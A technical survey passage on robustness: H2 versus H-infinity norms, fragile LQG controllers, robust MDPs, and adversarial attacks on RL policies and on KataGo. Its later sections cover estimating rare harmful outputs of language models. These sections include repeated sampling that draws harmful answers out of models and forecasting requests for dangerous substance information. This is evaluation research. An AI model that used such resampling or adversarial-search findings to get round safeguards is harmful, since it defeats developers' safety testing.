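Control theory has two standard measures of how strongly a stable system responds to disturbances. Both use its frequency response P, which describes how the system changes a steady oscillation at each frequency ω.

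The H2 norm is the root-mean-square output when independent white noise of unit strength enters every input channel. LQG control minimises this norm. The H∞ norm is the largest gain at any frequency. Its square is the highest ratio of output energy to input energy that any disturbance of finite energy can produce or approach, where a signal's energy is its squared magnitude added up over time. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2023) formulates H∞ control as minimising the highest cost that disturbances with a total energy of at most 1 can cause when the system starts from rest.

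For a system that moves in discrete steps, the definition of the H2 norm is

‖P‖₂² = (1/2π) ∫ tr(P*P) dω, with ω running from −π to π.

The trace, tr(P*P), adds up the squared gains from each input channel. With r channels, the two norms are related as follows.

1. At any frequency, the gain from one channel alone is at most ‖P‖∞, because the H∞ norm covers every combination of channels and every frequency.
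2. The trace is therefore at most r‖P‖∞².
3. The integral and the factor 1/2π average the trace over all frequencies, so ‖P‖₂² ≤ r‖P‖∞².

The worst-case gain is therefore an upper bound on the response to white noise, but it can be much larger than that response. Take xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + wₜ. Its squared H2 norm is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives x a standard deviation of 2.3. Its H∞ norm is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, because a push of 1 at every step drives x toward 10. The norms differ because white noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, while the adversary puts all of its power into the lowest one. The geometry resembles that of random directions, with frequencies in place of inputs. Changing 0.9 to 0.99 raises the squared H2 norm from 5.26 to about 50 and the squared H∞ norm from 100 to 10,000.

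In continuous time, no such bound exists. The integral runs over frequencies from minus to plus infinity, so a bound on the gain doesn't bound the integral. For example, the response b/(s + b) passes signals slower than about b and weakens faster ones. Its H∞ norm is 1 for every b, but its squared H2 norm is b/2, which grows without limit as b rises.

The difference comes from the noise. In discrete time, white noise in r channels has an average power of r per step, and the system can multiply that power by at most ‖P‖∞². In continuous time, white noise has equal power at every frequency, so its total power is infinite and a limit on the gain does not bound the output's power. Such noise is not among the finite-energy disturbances that the H∞ norm covers.

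The H∞ norm also explains the 1% margin in Doyle's example. A gain error of m − 1 is equivalent to adding the signal (m − 1)u at the actuator. The gain from a signal added there to the control action u is highest for slow signals, where it reaches 100. If m − 1 is below 0.01, a slow signal shrinks with each trip around the loop, but at 0.01 it sustains itself. The controller with the lowest H2 norm can therefore have a very large H∞ norm at another point in the loop.

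### Do sensible weights avoid the problem?

Engineers use LQG widely, often as part of model predictive control, and the counterexample may just reflect poorly chosen weights. With reasonable values of q and σ, a designer might never see such tiny margins.

Reducing those two numbers in Doyle's example helps, but not enough. As both approach zero, f and d approach 4, and the gain can still rise by at most 1/16, or 6.25%, which few engineers would accept for a real actuator.

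Changing where the noise enters helps much more. In the example, w disturbs both states. Suppose the designer instead assumes that it disturbs only x₂, where the actuator acts. With q = σ = 1, the gain can rise by only 8%. But if the designer sets σ to a million in the filter design, the filter weights its measurements far more heavily than its model, and the gain can fall to about half its nominal value or rise to six times it. If the real noise is weaker, however, this filter no longer gives the lowest average cost. The reply is therefore partly right, because suitable design choices can restore the margins, but minimising the average cost won't lead a designer to those choices.

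MacMillan and McCuller found thin margins in LQG controllers they designed for LIGO, a pair of American gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO uses feedback to keep its mirrors aligned, but the controllers add noise that can hide gravitational-wave signals. MacMillan and McCuller calculated controllers for one angular motion of the mirrors, using noise measurements from the detector in Hanford, Washington. Their cost function combined the mirrors' movement with the loss in the distance at which LIGO can detect merging neutron stars, and they tried many relative weights.

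All the LQG controllers had a phase margin below 10 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as an angle of the oscillation, that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Engineers usually want at least 30 degrees. The weights came from the observatory's needs, not from an attempt to break LQG. Still, LIGO may be an unusually hard case, because interferometers rarely have a natural penalty on control effort, which discourages aggressive control in many other applications.

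As a remedy, MacMillan and McCuller kept the LQG objective and added a limit γ on the loop's H∞ norm. The limit guarantees a phase margin of at least 1/γ radians, or about 45 degrees for γ = 1.27. The controllers they computed had margins of about that size but were noisier than the pure LQG designs. In the model, the new controllers still outperformed LIGO's hand-tuned one, with as little as a tenth of the loss of detection range and about a quarter of the mirror movement.

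MacMillan and McCuller point out that replacing the H2 norm with the H∞ norm, while keeping the same noise inputs and performance outputs, neither improves robustness nor minimises the noise. They had to apply the limit to a separate path through the loop, where a high gain means a small margin.

A finite average cost also doesn't show that a controller is far from instability. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the LQG cost stays finite as a sequence of controllers approaches the edge of the stable region. This can happen only if the limiting controller is degenerate, meaning that part of its internal state doesn't respond to measurements or doesn't affect its actions.

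### When the controller is learned from data

A fragile optimum is also hard to learn, because a learned model always contains some error. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, calculate how much data a learner needs when one or more of the system's parameters are unknown. For one unknown parameter and N recorded runs, the excess cost over the optimal controller is at least

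H/(4·F·N).

Here H measures how sharply the cost curves upward as the error in the parameter estimate grows, and F is the information each run contains about the parameter. The formula bounds the excess cost, averaged over random data, on the worst-case system within a small distance of the assumed one. It applies to any learning algorithm that produces suitably stable linear controllers, once N is large enough.

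Lee and colleagues applied it to a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example in which the actuator's gain is unknown. Here σ is both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ falls, the optimal cost and F each approach a constant, but H grows as 2,048/σ^1.5. Making σ a hundred times smaller therefore requires about a thousand times as much data for the same excess cost.

Better sensors make learning harder. When sensor noise is low and the penalty on effort is small, the optimal controller becomes very aggressive. One mode of the loop then shrinks by only about √σ per step, so a small error in the model can make it grow instead. Adding fictitious noise to the design restores some robustness, but the controller then remains slightly suboptimal no matter how much data is collected.

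More data doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Suppose a learner estimates one part of the actuator's effect correctly but fixes another part at a value that is off by ε. The excess cost is then proportional to ε²H, which does not depend on N. As σ falls, the excess cost from even a small modelling error becomes arbitrarily large.

Lee and colleagues also constructed a system that is stable without any control and shows the same effect. Its H grows at the same rate, but with a factor of 2.53 instead of 2,048. Measuring the whole state does not guarantee a margin in discrete time either. Even when the controller measures both states of the first system, the loop becomes unstable if the gain rises by some amount less than 2√σ, which is less than 2% when σ is 0.0001.

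Lee and colleagues call their main example contrived and know of no immediate physical application. But they note that similar sensitivity is common in systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others.

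## Policies that act in sequence, and perturbations timed against them

A linear feedback loop with fixed settings responds to a given push in the same way whenever it comes. For a robot crossing a building, however, the harm from a push depends on its timing as well as its size and direction, because the robot passes some places where a push does nothing and others where it is disastrous.

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in some state, such as a position on a map. The policy picks an action, which has a cost, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count less. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

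### One gust in 50 steps

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps along a fixed path, two of them beside a drop, and a gust of wind hits it at exactly one step. A gust beside the drop brings a penalty of 1,000, and a gust elsewhere brings none. If the timing is random, the gust hits beside the drop with probability 2/50, so the average penalty is 40, compared with 1,000 if an adversary chooses the timing.

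The ratio grows as the path gets longer. With 500 steps, two of them still beside the drop, the average falls to 4 and the worst case stays at 1,000. The extra safe steps improve the random test's result but don't protect against the adversary.

The adversary needs to know which steps matter, though. If it can only narrow them down to ten candidates, two of which matter, the expected loss is 200. Natural disturbances can also come at the steps that matter, since wind is often strongest at the edge of a cliff.

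Some tests limit the total disturbance over a run, so an adversary can save it for the moment when it does the most harm. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) studies adversaries that falsify a policy's observations and have one budget ε for the whole run. In one version, the squared lengths of the changes may add up to at most ε². An adversary who spreads this budget evenly over 50 steps can make a change of about 0.14ε at each step, but one who waits can use the full ε in a single step, such as when the policy is beside a drop.

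Li and colleagues build on a 2021 theorem that covers every such schedule. It applies to policies that add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to their own observations. If such a policy completes a share p of its runs safely without an adversary, it completes at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

safely against any adversary, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 99% and ε = σ, the guarantee is about 91%. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula because the guarantee has to hold in every environment, including one where everything depends on the first observation. There, the adversary does best to spend the whole budget at once. The drawback is that the policy must always act on noisy observations, which may make it worse at its task.

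### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones. The lowest cost that a policy can guarantee from state s onward, V(s), then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + γ · max Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum covers every list of probabilities p in the set allowed for that state and action. The calculation works from the inside out:

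1. Start with an estimate of V for every state.
2. For each action, let the adversary choose the allowed probabilities that make the expected future cost highest. It does this by moving probability from cheap next states to costly ones.
3. Multiply that cost by γ and add the action's immediate cost.
4. Let the policy pick the action with the lowest total, which becomes the new estimate of V(s).

Repeating these steps for all states converges on the right answer, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

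Suppose the agent can avoid the two dangerous steps by taking a detour, which carries a penalty of 50. In the nominal model, which is the engineer's best guess, the agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each of the two steps, and the set allows up to 4%. A fall carries a penalty of 1,000 and ends the trip. There is no discounting.

At the second dangerous step, the worst expected cost is 4% of 1,000, or 40. At the first, it is 40 plus 96% of 40, or 78.4. The detour has a lower cost, so the robust policy takes it. With a slip chance of 1%, the expected cost is 10 at the second step and 19.9 at the first, so the nominal policy takes the path. If the nominal model is right, the robust policy's expected cost is about 30 higher than necessary on every trip.

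The adversary's power also depends on which measure of distance between probabilities defines the set. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) analyses three measures. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. By this measure, raising the chance of a slip from 1% to 4% is a change of 0.03.

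The set of models can also be defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the adversary less freedom. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) shows that the worst model in such a set multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the next state gets better. A next state with a nominal probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however large the set. If an engineer's nominal model excludes falls, the worst case will exclude them too.

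They also tested a grid world in which an agent must pass a cliff and sometimes moves in the wrong direction by accident. The agent walked along the edge under the best policy for the nominal model, but tended to keep away from it under the best policy for the worst model.

### When the adversary cannot choose each state separately

The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose the probabilities at each state independently of its choices at other states. Researchers call the set of all the combinations it can choose rectangular, because it combines a separate set for each state, as a rectangle combines two intervals. This independence makes the step-by-step calculation possible, but it can also let the adversary choose probabilities that could not occur together.

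Suppose the drop is on the left at the first dangerous step and on the right at the second, and only a steady wind changes the slip chances. Wind from the right raises the first chance to 4% and lowers the second to zero, and wind from the left does the reverse. Either way, the path's expected cost is 40, which is less than the detour's. The rectangular calculation still gives 78.4 because it allows the wind to reverse between the two steps. That figure is correct if the wind can reverse that fast.

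In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead limit the combined change in all the transition probabilities. If that change is measured by ordinary Euclidean distance, the set of allowed environments is a ball, and the smallest rectangular set around it resembles a cube. With ten independent numbers, a ball fills 0.25% of the cube around it, and with 20 it fills about one part in 40 million. Most of the cube lies near its corners, where many probabilities take extreme values at once. Kumar and colleagues argue that such environments are very unlikely.

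How far the rectangular set overstates the worst case depends on how the harm is spread across states, not on the set's volume. Suppose the harm rises at the same constant rate with the change at each of 50 states. The cube allows the full change at every state at once, but the ball allows only 1/√50 of it at each, so the cube's worst increase is about 7.1 (√50) times as large. If only one state matters, both sets have the same worst case, because the ball also allows the full change at a single state.

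For coupled sets in general, finding the worst model for a fixed policy is NP-hard. Kumar and colleagues show that the proof doesn't apply to their sets, provided the changes are small enough to keep every probability valid. They split the ball into infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among states and actions. In each set, the worst model shifts the next-state probabilities in the same direction for every state and action, by an amount that depends on the share of the budget assigned there. Their method searches for the most harmful division, which gives more of the budget to states the agent visits often.

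In the same computing time, this search found much worse models than random sampling, which improved slowly because there are so many directions to try. But one step of the method is approximate, and a general-purpose optimiser found slightly worse models on average, though it sometimes got stuck. The method therefore doesn't prove that the worst model it finds is the worst possible.

### What the nominal policy can lose

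Papers on these problems usually measure performance by reward, which the policy is meant to raise and the adversary to lower. In the rest of this section, a low reward means the policy did badly.

Panaganti and Kalathil prove that, in the worst case, the best policy for the nominal model can earn less than the robust policy by an amount of order 1/(1 − γ). If rewards are at most 1, no policy's total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the gap cannot grow faster than this.

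The proof uses two states. In the first, the agent can stay, with a reward of 0, or move to the second, with a reward of −100γ/99. In the nominal model it then remains in the second state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the alternative model it receives 1 once and returns to the first state. The nominal policy always moves, so in the alternative model every round trip has a slightly negative discounted reward, and the total is −γ/(99(1 − γ²)). The robust policy stays in the first state and gets 0.

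With γ = 0.99 the nominal policy's loss is about 0.5, and with γ = 0.999 it is about 5, so the loss does grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). But the robust policy gives up far more in the nominal model, where with γ = 0.99 it still earns 0 while the nominal policy earns 98. The robust policy is better on average only if the alternative model has a probability above 99%.

The case for robustness is much stronger in a different example. Suppose a safe action leads to a state with a reward of 0.9 at every step. A risky action leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step in the nominal model, but 0 in the alternative. With γ = 0.99, the nominal policy takes the risky action and has a return of 99 in the nominal model and 0 in the alternative, while the robust policy has a return of 89.1 in both. The robust policy therefore has the higher average return when the probability of the alternative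 is above 10%. The theorem gives the rate at which the gap can grow, but the choice between the policies depends on the size of the returns and the probability of each model.

### Altering observations, actions or dynamics

An adversary that alters the dynamics, as in the robust Bellman equation, changes what follows from the agent's action but not the action itself. An adversary that falsifies observations can only make the agent take an action that its policy would take in some nearby state, so it has no effect on a policy that ignores observations. An adversary that alters actions can impose any action within its limit, even one that the policy would never choose.

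The harm from false observations therefore depends on how sharply the policy responds to them. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use a bound on the reward that the best observation adversary can take away:

loss ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · F

R is the largest reward per step. F is the largest change the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance and averaged over the states the agent visits. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 × R × F. But no policy can lose more than 200R, so the bound is informative only if F is below about 1%.

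Pedley and colleagues prove that pruning, which removes weights from a network, can never raise a looser version of this bound, but the actual harm can still rise. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, one of their four pruning methods reduced the average reward under attack to 90% of the unpruned network's, even at that method's best pruning level.

### Rewards under random and chosen disturbance

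Reinforcement learning can search for the worst adversary as well as for a good policy. The tester holds the agent's policy fixed, treats it as part of the environment and trains the adversary to minimize the agent's reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with adversaries that alter the agent's observations in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, and their attacks were much stronger than earlier ones.

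Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, found strong action disturbances without training a separate adversary. They trained a network to estimate the remaining reward after each action, assuming every later action is changed in the worst allowed way. At each step, they then used a gradient search to look for the change to the current action that makes this estimate lowest.

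The table gives average rewards for policies trained normally with TD3, a standard algorithm. Each policy controls a simulated walking or running robot through motor commands between −1 and 1, and a disturbance can change any command by at most ε.

| Robot | ε | No disturbance | Random | Random, always full size | Chosen, short-sighted | Chosen, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
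| Walker2d | 0.2 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

Random disturbance reduced Ant's reward by 2%, well within the statistical error, while the planning adversary reduced it by 87%. Hopper lost about a third of its reward even under random disturbance.

The last two columns show the effect of planning. Both adversaries choose a change at every step, within the same limit. The short-sighted one minimises the reward the agent would earn if there were no further changes, while the other accounts for its own later changes. On Ant, the agent earns 3,435 against the short-sighted adversary and 719 against the one that plans.

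Ant has only eight motor commands, too few for the geometry of random directions to create a huge gap between random and worst-case perturbations at any single step. But a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the changes over a whole run form a single perturbation with up to 8,000 components. Random changes cancel over time as well as across motors, while a planned sequence can keep pushing the robot toward a fall.

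Under the planning adversary, training with random noise raised Ant's reward to 2,130 but left HalfCheetah's almost unchanged at 2,902. Nie and colleagues' method, which trains against planned disturbances, gave the highest reward in every test on all four robots, including the test without disturbance. Its policies still lost between 54% and 75% of their reward under the planning adversary. An older approach that trains a policy and an adversary together produced a far too cautious policy for Ant, which earned only 705 with no disturbance.

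An adversary can also make a policy much less safe while barely reducing its reward. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scores safety separately, with a cost for crossing a boundary or speeding. In its Ball-Run task, a simulated ball has to move fast without leaving a safe corridor. A policy without robustness training had an average safety cost of 4.6 with no disturbance and 5.2 with random errors in its observations. When an adversary chose the errors within the same limit, the safety cost rose to 242, but the reward fell by only 7%. A policy trained on random noise had a nearly perfect safety cost of 0.2 with random errors, but 140 under the adversary.

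This adversary limits how much its errors change from one step to the next, so the false readings drift instead of jumping. It isn't always the strongest attack. In a task where a car circles a hazard, it raised the untreated policy's safety cost to 2.7, while an attack aimed only at that cost raised it to 25.6. In another task, the average cost was 54.5 under random noise but only 30.8 under the adversary, so the adversary had not found the worst case. A likely reason is that it also aims to lower the reward, not just to raise the safety cost.

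### Opponents in Go

An opponent in a game is limited only by the rules, not by a bound ε on the size of a perturbation. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than the best humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes opponents trained against a fixed version of KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat them. Their most effective strategy was to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capture the ring. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

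The opponent is part of the dynamics of KataGo's decision process, because the next position KataGo faces depends on the opponent's move. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so its nominal model was an opponent much like itself. The perturbation set was every legal way for the opponent to play, with the board and KataGo's own moves left unaltered. A set limited to small changes around self-play would probably have excluded this opponent's way of playing.

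KataGo's earlier record against people was a fair estimate of how it would do against players who didn't know the trick. Once the trick was public, anyone could use it, so KataGo became more likely to lose this way even though the program hadn't changed.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-built positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks and would have passed a test limited to them. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

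## What a clean record of random tests can show

KataGo's wins against people did not reveal the ring weakness. Testers of other systems often have a similar record, with thousands of random trials and no failures. Such a record limits how high the failure probability is likely to be, but it can't show that the probability is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time:

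1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n trials with no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true probability is above 3/n, a tester has less than a 5% chance of seeing a clean record.

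After 10,000 clean trials, the limit on the failure probability is 3 in 10,000. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out, the expected number of failures in use is the failure probability times the number of queries. If the system makes ten million decisions a day, the clean record is consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. A system that fails 1,000 times a day would pass this test 37% of the time.

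To limit the expected failures to one a day, the tester would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of daily decisions. Raising the confidence to 99% would take only about 1.5 times as many trials for the same limit, because the limit becomes 4.6/n instead of 3/n.

A clean record also gives little evidence about which of two systems is safer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs each, the original model and a version trained to write safer code typically had no failures, so either failure rate could be anything up to 0.15%. Showing that the training had helped took a few hundred thousand runs.

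### What the rule assumes

The rule requires independent trials drawn from the distribution the system will meet in use. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts, each run 100 times, and each prompt either always fails or never fails. The repeats then add no information, so the effective n is 100 and the limit is 3%, which allows up to 300,000 failures a day.

The distribution of test inputs matters most when failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test without that fraction would have missed most of the errors.

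Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that testers usually assume perturbations follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution but rarely know the real one. Rossolini's random searches used up to 700,000 draws per image. A search of that length that found no failures would put an upper limit of about 4 in a million on the failure probability, but only for the kind of noise he drew.

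The tester must also recognise failures. If an automatic judge notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Repeated tries

If each try fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 10% for 1,000 tries, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. A batch of 10,000 tries has one failure on average, but about 37% of such batches have none and others have several.

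Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect with 313 harmful requests, using no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, which gives one fixed answer per request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

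Part of the rise could come from the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by itself, mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was better than that. If false flags were equally likely on every request, their rate for Olmo can't have been much above 2 in 100,000. At the same rate, they would account for at most about 18% of requests for Llama, far below 74%.

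How much repetition matters depends on whether the user wants the failure. For accidental failures, the expected number across all users usually matters most. But someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one, and can keep sending the same request until they get it.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, nearly all the draws in plain sampling are cases that don't fail. If a failure probability p is estimated from n draws, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100/p draws.

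Importance sampling draws more often where the tester expects failures, then corrects for having done so. Let P be the distribution in use, Q the one the tester samples from, and f(x) equal 1 if case x fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n draws x₁, …, xₙ is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from Q.

Each failure's weight is the ratio P/Q. If Q produces a case a thousand times as often as P does, a failure on that case counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

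Suppose a system fails when a standard Gaussian input exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. Plain sampling needs about 100 million draws to estimate the failure rate with a 10% error. If the sampling distribution is shifted to centre on 4.75, half the draws fail. Each failure is then weighted to correct for the shift, by about 1/79,000 at the threshold and by less farther out. This method needs only about 540 draws for the same 10% error.

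The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails below −3.5, which the tester doesn't know. The true failure probability is then about 234 in a million. Draws from the shifted distribution land in that region less than once in 10¹⁵, so the tester still reports one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. An ordinary test with 10,000 draws would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

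The formula is still right on average, because a draw from the missed region would have a weight of more than a trillion, but no tester will see such a draw. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the weights of the observed failures can't show that the sampler covers the unobserved ones.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured such a miss. They altered a model to make failures common by reversing, then exaggerating, the changes that further training had made to its word probabilities. In one secure-coding task, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 1% as high, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of the counted rate. None of the programs behind the 21 failures had appeared among the altered model's failures.

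A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the samples from P itself. Kim and colleagues used shares between 10% and 50%. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10, so a single draw can't distort the estimate as badly. But in the Gaussian example, the 54 draws from P (10% of 540) would still miss the second region about 99% of the time.

### Learned search for failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with a learned search on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid robot starts from a random standing pose and fails if it falls.

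The finished agents failed too rarely to provide many training examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of each agent. The network predicts how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. They searched for a failure by drawing 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, running the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until it failed. They estimated the failure probability with importance sampling, drawing risky starts more often.

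The table gives the number of runs each method needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value with 95% probability.

| Task | Goal | Random testing | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving | Estimate the probability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
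| Humanoid | Estimate the probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The humanoid's training took about 300,000 runs. A random test that long would still have had a 7% chance of finding no failures, and most tests are much shorter than training. In a separate comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed during random testing, so the tester could not rank those 36 against each other.

The learned method helped much more with finding a failure than with estimating the probability of failure. For the humanoid, it needed about 3,100 times fewer runs to find a failure but only 34 times fewer to estimate the probability. A search can stop at the first failure, however unusual, while an estimate needs samples from every kind of failure that contributes much to that probability. Both uses rely on weaker agents failing in ways similar to the final agent.

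### Estimating rare failures of language models

Angell and colleagues later applied importance sampling to language models. They sampled from an altered copy of each model, in which a vector added to the internal activations made harmful answers more likely. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one failure.

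Yang and colleagues instead trained the model's weights to make a chosen event more common. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. For the rarest events on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate after this training, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. These estimates are rough, but 128 samples from the unmodified model would almost certainly not have included the event at all.

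Importance sampling reduces the number of runs most when failures are concentrated. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics problems, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling in the best case, where one number in the question accounted for 81% of the errors. Where the errors were spread out, it needed almost as many runs as plain sampling.

Reichherzer and colleagues' main method measures the failure rate of the altered model and how fast that rate changes with the size of the alteration, then extends the trend back to the normal model without reweighting. For 37 of 41 failure rates, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. It was also close in the task where importance sampling gave only 1% of the rate. But the method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, and its worst estimates were too low by a factor of eight and too high by a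 factor of five.

Another approach splits a rare failure into stages. If a failure requires passing six stages, each with a chance of one in ten, its probability is one in a million. The tester can restart runs from each stage and estimate the six chances separately. In the ideal case, where the restarted runs are independent, estimating the probability with a 10% error takes about 32,000 partial runs instead of 100 million full ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with unfinished answers, moving samples toward the ones that look most likely to end in the rare event. This requires a good signal of which answers are on the way to failure, but it doesn't require altering the model.

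### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Most of these estimates apply to a fixed request or a known set of requests, but developers also need to know about requests their tests did not include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the risk of the most dangerous request in a large deployment from a few hundred test requests.

Jones and colleagues start with each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester may be able to measure this probability even after seeing only harmless answers. Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They fit a straight line between log n and −log(−log q(n)), using the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, and extend it to larger n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high and low values,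 gives some reason to expect a straight line.

On such a line, −log q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one request in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly be clean, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is that it would produce the behaviour about one time in ten.

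Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test values. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 1.7 average, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer can't rely on a single forecast.

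In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one exact sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The same information in different words did not count. A smaller experiment sampled full answers and looked for a key term anywhere in them. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates for all harmful answers, and their forecasts for unseen requests were also close. But they used 30% of their requests to forecast the other 70%, a set only about twice as large. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by up to nearly three orders of magnitude, though forecasts for a model that receives a billion requests would require extrapolating by another four. Their test requests and simulated deployments also came from the same distribution, so the results don't show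 what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

### Estimating a probability or proving that a failure exists

In Uesato and colleagues' driving experiment, a search for failures found a crash after about five runs, but the agent crashed in only about one in 1,000 ordinary runs. Treating the search's success rate as the risk of a crash in ordinary use would overstate that risk about 200 times. To turn search results into a probability, a tester must know how much more often the search produced each case than ordinary use would, and the search must reach every important kind of failure. An attack that follows the gradient to a single input usually meets neither condition.

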